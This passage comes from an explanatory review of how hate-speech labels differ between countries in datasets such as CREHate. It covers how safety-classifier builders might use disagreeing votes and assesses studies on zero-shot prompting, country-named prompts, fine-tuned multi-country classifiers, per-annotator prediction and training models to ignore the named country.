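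The best evidence on differences between countries comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They sorted countries into four groups using the World Values Survey and looked for items that probably only one group would judge unsafe. These made up 13.1% of a larger DICES set of 990 conversations, with annotators in India and the US, and 11.1% of the CREHate posts they could test. Some items would qualify even if the groups were random, and under a stricter threshold the share across all their datasets falls to about 3%.

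### What a builder can do with the votes

Someone building a safety classifier has several options, shown below for the invented post with 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2 hate votes.

| Choice | Target for the classifier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled label | Hate | Twelve opposing votes disappear |
| A label per country | Hate in one country, non-hate in four | Which country's label applies? |
| A distribution of votes | 52% hate | How high must the share be to block a post? |
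| A written policy | Whatever follows from the policy | Who writes it? |

With one label per country, the builder still has to decide whose standard applies when, for example, an Australian writes a post about Malays that people read in Singapore. Country also explains little of the variation between individuals. After Saakyan and colleagues accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, adding cultural background reduced the unexplained variation between CREHate's annotators by only about 1%.

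A distribution keeps more information than a single label, but a safety classifier still has to block the text or let it through. It would block the invented post, at 52%, if the threshold were 50% but not if it were 60%. Pooling the countries into one figure also loses the information that one country was unanimous, unless the builder keeps a separate distribution for each country.

A more basic objection is that counting votes can't decide what ought to be removed. Votes show what people consider hateful, and if most people in a country despise a minority, abuse of that minority may be labelled as non-hate even when the count is accurate. One CREHate post praises Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Saakyan and colleagues report that 11 of 15 annotators from one group of countries labelled it as harmful, but only 1 of 5 from another. That difference doesn't justify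 giving gay people in the second group of countries less protection.

Perspectivists can reply that a written policy has the same problem, because its writers have a perspective too. Basile and colleagues want builders to ask whose opinion a model relies on, and a single label makes that hard to see. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a vague policy often requires choosing between values.

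This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a policy is neutral, but it leaves open what a builder should do with the perspectives after collecting them. Xu and Jurgens find that most work on fairness in this field reports gaps between groups without specifying what outcome would be fair.

The votes are probably most useful as evidence for the people who write the policy. They can help show that a word is an insult in one country and harmless in another, or that a definition is unclear to annotators. Policy writers still have to decide what to remove, but a written rule at least lets other people see that decision and argue with it.

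## Can a model predict each country's labels?

A developer who wants one label per country can't pay 25 people to vote on every new post, so a model has to predict the votes. Researchers have tried this with CREHate in two ways. In zero-shot prompting, they ask a language model whether a post is hateful, without giving it any examples or training it on the dataset. In fine-tuning, they train a model further on some of CREHate's labelled posts and test it on the rest.

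A model can score well on either test without knowing anything about how the countries differ. Suppose it gives a single answer per post and always picks the label that most of the five countries chose. It will match all five labels on 56.2% of the posts, four on another 25.5% and three on the remaining 18.3%. Its average accuracy will be

0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.8 + 0.183 × 0.6 = 0.876

or 87.6%, which is higher than any average accuracy that researchers have reported below. Another useful benchmark is 78.8%, the average agreement between two countries. A model that scores about 78% matches a typical country's labels roughly as well as another country's annotators do.

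### Five models without training

Lee and colleagues asked five language models to label all 1,580 posts as "hate" or "non-hate". Each prompt included the definition of hate speech that the annotators had read. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so the team wrote five versions of the question, used each with the options in both orders, and averaged the accuracy over the ten formats.

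| Model | UK | US | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Orca 2 | 70.0% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 68.6% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| OPT | 66.3% | 69.3% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 64.1% |

These scores are now history. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

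GPT-4's accuracy is 5.99 points higher on the US labels than on Singapore's. The paper's text gives the gap as 6.79 points, but that figure covers only the 980 re-annotated posts. The US and Singapore labels differ on about 23% of all posts, and on each of these GPT-4's answer must match exactly one country's label. A six-point gap means it matched the US label on about 63% of them. With this many posts, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split.

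Lee and colleagues call this a cultural bias towards the core Anglosphere, but human annotators show much the same gap. South Africa's labels match those of the US 6 points more often than they match Singapore's, and for the UK's labels the difference is 5 points. Singapore's labels are harder for anyone else to match, perhaps partly because its annotators agree less with one another.

To check whether inconsistent labels explained the gap, the team also scored the models on only the posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the US and 87.1% for Singapore. This gap is better evidence of a real difference, since five people rarely agree by accident. The unanimous posts differ between the two countries, so Singapore's could be harder, but GPT-3.5 did better on the Singapore posts (85.1%) than on the US posts (82.6%).

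The cause of GPT-4's errors is less clear. On unanimous labels, the gap is about 9 points for the re-annotated posts and 6 for the country-specific ones, a quarter of which come from Singaporean sources. If GPT-4 mainly lacked knowledge of Singapore, one might expect the gap to be larger on the country-specific posts. It may have understood most of the posts but applied a standard closer to that of the American annotators.

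The table doesn't really support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that current language models tend to be more accurate on Anglosphere labels. GPT-3.5 scored higher for Singapore than for the US, and Flan-T5-XXL scored lowest for the US. Orca 2's scores are all within 1.4 points of each other. OPT scored highest for the US, but did better for South Africa than for the UK or Australia. Even GPT-4 did as well for South Africa as for Australia, so the main evidence for the claim is GPT-4's low score for Singapore.

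### Naming the country in the prompt

Lee and colleagues then named a country in each GPT-4 prompt. In two of the five versions, they asked whether the post was hate in that country. In the other three, they asked GPT-4 to answer as someone from there, for example by telling it "You are from Singapore".

Naming a country in the prompt changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's answers but didn't make them match that country's labels any better. Accuracy on Singapore's labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3% when the prompt named Singapore, and the answers still matched the UK's labels best. Accuracy on the UK's labels stayed the same when the prompt named the UK, and the other three countries' scores fell by less than a point.

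In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion using the same dataset. They began each prompt with "The following statement was made in" and a country's name, then gave the post and asked whether it was hateful. They tested Flan-T5-XXL on all 1,580 posts and GPT-3.5 on a sample of 500, and measured agreement with the named country's labels using Cohen's kappa. Without a country in the prompt, kappa against the overall majority label was 0.30 for Flan-T5-XXL and 0.52 for GPT-3.5.

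Naming the country improved Flan-T5-XXL's agreement with the labels from all five countries. Masud and colleagues report this for no other model. The effect sizes for Flan-T5-XXL ranged from 0.71 for the UK to 1.50 for South Africa, with 0.83 for Singapore. These measure the change relative to how much the scores vary, not how many more posts the model got right. With the country named, GPT-3.5 still agreed less with South Africa and Singapore than with the other three countries.

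Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. They tested different models, and Flan-T5-XXL had more room to improve than GPT-4. The prompt wording also differed. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 whose standard to apply, while Masud and colleagues told their models which country the post came from. The latter paired every post with each of the five countries in turn, so at least four of the five statements about its origin were false. Neither team tried both wordings on the same model, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

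The difference in scoring is probably more important. Lee and colleagues compared the answers to each country's prompt with all five countries' labels, while Masud and colleagues compared theirs only with the labels of the country named in the prompt. If adding any sentence to the prompt made Flan-T5-XXL agree more with every country's labels, Masud and colleagues' results would look the same.

Another of their experiments suggests that this could have happened. They told Flan-T5-XXL that a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone with a PhD, had labelled the post hateful. They said this about every post, whatever its real label, so it carried no information about the post. Yet kappa against the majority label rose from 0.30 to between 0.39 and 0.46 for every kind of person they tried.

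Masud and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to answer as a particular kind of person. The share of posts it labelled hateful ranged from 43% as an irreligious person to 64% as a Black or Middle Eastern person. They could compare these answers only with the overall majority label, so the experiment can't show whether the answers came closer to the views of those groups. They warn against using language models as substitutes for annotators from a demographic group.

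### Training on the countries' labels

Fine-tuning trains a model directly on each country's labels. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven relatively small language models on 70% of the posts, using another 15% to monitor training and the remaining 15% for the final test. In each model, an encoder turns the post into a list of numbers, and an output layer uses them to estimate the probability that the post is hateful.

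The simplest approach is to train five separate classifiers, each on one country's labels. The team compared this with three designs that put all five countries into one model:

- **Multi-labelling:** A single output layer produces five probabilities at once, one per country. The training algorithm compares them with the five country labels and adjusts the whole model to reduce the errors.
- **Multi-task learning:** Each country has its own output layer, but all five use the same encoder. The encoder learns from every country's labels, while each output layer learns from only one country's.
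- **Culture tags:** The model has one output, and a tag such as [AU] before the post tells it which country's label to predict. Each post appears in training five times, with a different tag and that country's label. To get a prediction for Singapore, the user puts Singapore's tag before a new post.

Culture tags have the practical advantage that a post doesn't need labels from all five countries. A builder could add 500 posts that only Singaporeans had labelled.

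The scores below are for Twitter-RoBERTa, which had the best average among the single-country classifiers. They are macro-F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for hate and non-hate, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Design | UK | US | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per country | 74.3 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| Multi-labelling | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
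| Multi-task learning | 77.0 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Culture tags | 79.5 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 70.7 | 73.5 |

The test set holds only about 237 posts. For a classifier that is right about 75% of the time, that gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A gap of two or three points between designs may therefore be chance, so the table can't show which of the three shared designs is best.

It is more likely that sharing helps. Across seven models and five countries, multi-task learning beat the single-country classifier in 31 of 35 comparisons, and culture tags did so in 28. These comparisons all use the same few test posts, so they are weaker evidence than 35 separate experiments, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

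This doesn't show that the shared models learned what is distinctive about each country. Training on five labels per post also gives a model a better estimate of which posts people in general find hateful, because errors in one country's labels partly cancel out. Separating the two effects would require comparing the shared models with a classifier trained on a single pooled label, but Lee and colleagues compared them only with the single-country classifiers.

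The single-country classifiers learned somewhat different standards. Their predictions agreed on 82.1% of the test posts on average. For the post "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black", the classifier trained on South African labels predicted hate and the other four predicted non-hate, and each prediction matched the label from that classifier's country. The post probably refers to the "rainbow nation", a common name for post-apartheid South Africa. But the team picked this example to illustrate the differences, and classifiers can also disagree because each has learned from different labelling errors.

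### Predicting individual annotators

Cai and Zafarani set a harder task, predicting how each annotator voted. Their scores aren't comparable with those for country labels, because a model that predicts a country's label perfectly will still be wrong about the two annotators outvoted in a three-two split.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 predicted 71.1% of the votes correctly when given each annotator's nationality, age, religion and other background facts. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 76.4%, but it had the advantage of being fine-tuned on other votes in the dataset and receiving each annotator's ID number.

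Cai and Zafarani's own method reached 77.4%. It pools the votes of everyone who shares a combination of background facts, such as "American and Christian". It then represents each annotator as a weighted sum of their combinations, and a classifier combines this with information about the post.

Removing all information about the annotator lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 76.2%. This fits the earlier evidence that background explains little of the disagreement between individuals.

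Another check in the paper casts doubt on the full method's score. Accuracy was still 76.3% when the classifier couldn't see the text of the post, even though it should then have had almost no information to use, because the test posts were new to it. Most likely, a second representation of each post, which the method derives from annotators' votes, included information from votes on the test posts. Without that representation, the method scored 76.8%, less than half a percentage point above BERT.

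Cai and Zafarani also tested which information about an annotator is useful in a prompt, using Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Given only the post, it predicted 57.2% of votes correctly. Adding the annotator's background gave 56.8%, and adding five posts the annotator had already labelled gave 61.5%. This is plausible, because past labels show someone's standard more directly than their nationality or religion does. But Llama-2-7B was not much better than a coin flip at this task, and they didn't repeat the comparison with GPT-5.

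Past labels may help less with people whose views are unusual. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including SBIC but not CREHate. The algorithms were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with others. This could be because those annotators hold minority views or because they answer erratically. The number of labels an annotator had provided made no significant difference to accuracy.

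### A higher score from a larger model

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average accuracy on country labels, 83.7%. Its system scored 85.3% for the US and 81.4% for Singapore, a gap of 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4. On posts where all of Singapore's annotators agreed, it scored 92.8%, while GPT-4 had scored 87.1%.

CALM has 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and builds on Qwen3-32B, an open model. It separates a post's meaning from cultural cues such as idioms and tone, and passes the cues through specialised parts of the network. It then checks whether its answer fits the cultural identity it inferred, and can revise the answer once.

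The comparison with GPT-4 is unfair. Shen and colleagues trained CALM for the task, whereas GPT-4's figures are Lee and colleagues' zero-shot scores from 2024, which cover all 1,580 posts. Shen and colleagues don't state how they divided CREHate into training and test posts. If they tested CALM only on posts it hadn't trained on, the two models were tested on different sets of posts. If they tested it on all 1,580, its training data may have included many of the answers.

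It is also unclear whether the cultural components produced the improvement. Shen and colleagues measured their effect by removing them one at a time, but they did this on a different dataset about cultural knowledge. For CREHate, they give no score for Qwen3-32B with ordinary fine-tuning, which might have done nearly as well. The average of 83.7% is also below the 87.6% that a model could reach by giving every country the same answer.

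### Training a model to ignore the country

All of these researchers would count it as a success if a model changed its verdict to match a country's annotators. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026), in *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, instead train models to give the same verdict whatever country the prompt names. They worry that if a chatbot remembers where a user lives, this could change which posts it recognises as hate speech.

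One study used posts from MetaHate, a collection of 36 English datasets, and told five open models to adopt the identity of someone from a particular country, such as Afghanistan, Nigeria or Russia. Macro-F1 fell in all five models. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and the model missed over 71% of the hateful posts when a country was named, compared with 32% without one.

Piot and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with a penalty for labelling the same post differently depending on whether the prompt named a country. They report that this improved performance with both kinds of prompt.

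MetaHate has no separate labels from Afghans or Nigerians, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged the posts differently. It treats the existing label as correct for everyone and counts any change from it as an error. On CREHate, the same change could be correct for one country and wrong for another.

Whether verdicts should differ by country is a separate question, but a model loses little by being trained to answer consistently across countries if its changes don't reflect what people in each country think. That seems to have been true of GPT-4, whose answers changed when the prompt named Singapore but didn't get closer to Singapore's labels. The loss would be greater for a model that could predict where countries differ, because the training would teach it to stop doing so. Average accuracy over all posts is a poor test of that ability. A better test would use only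 the 692 posts on which the countries disagree, and check whether the model's answers change from country to country in the same way as the labels.
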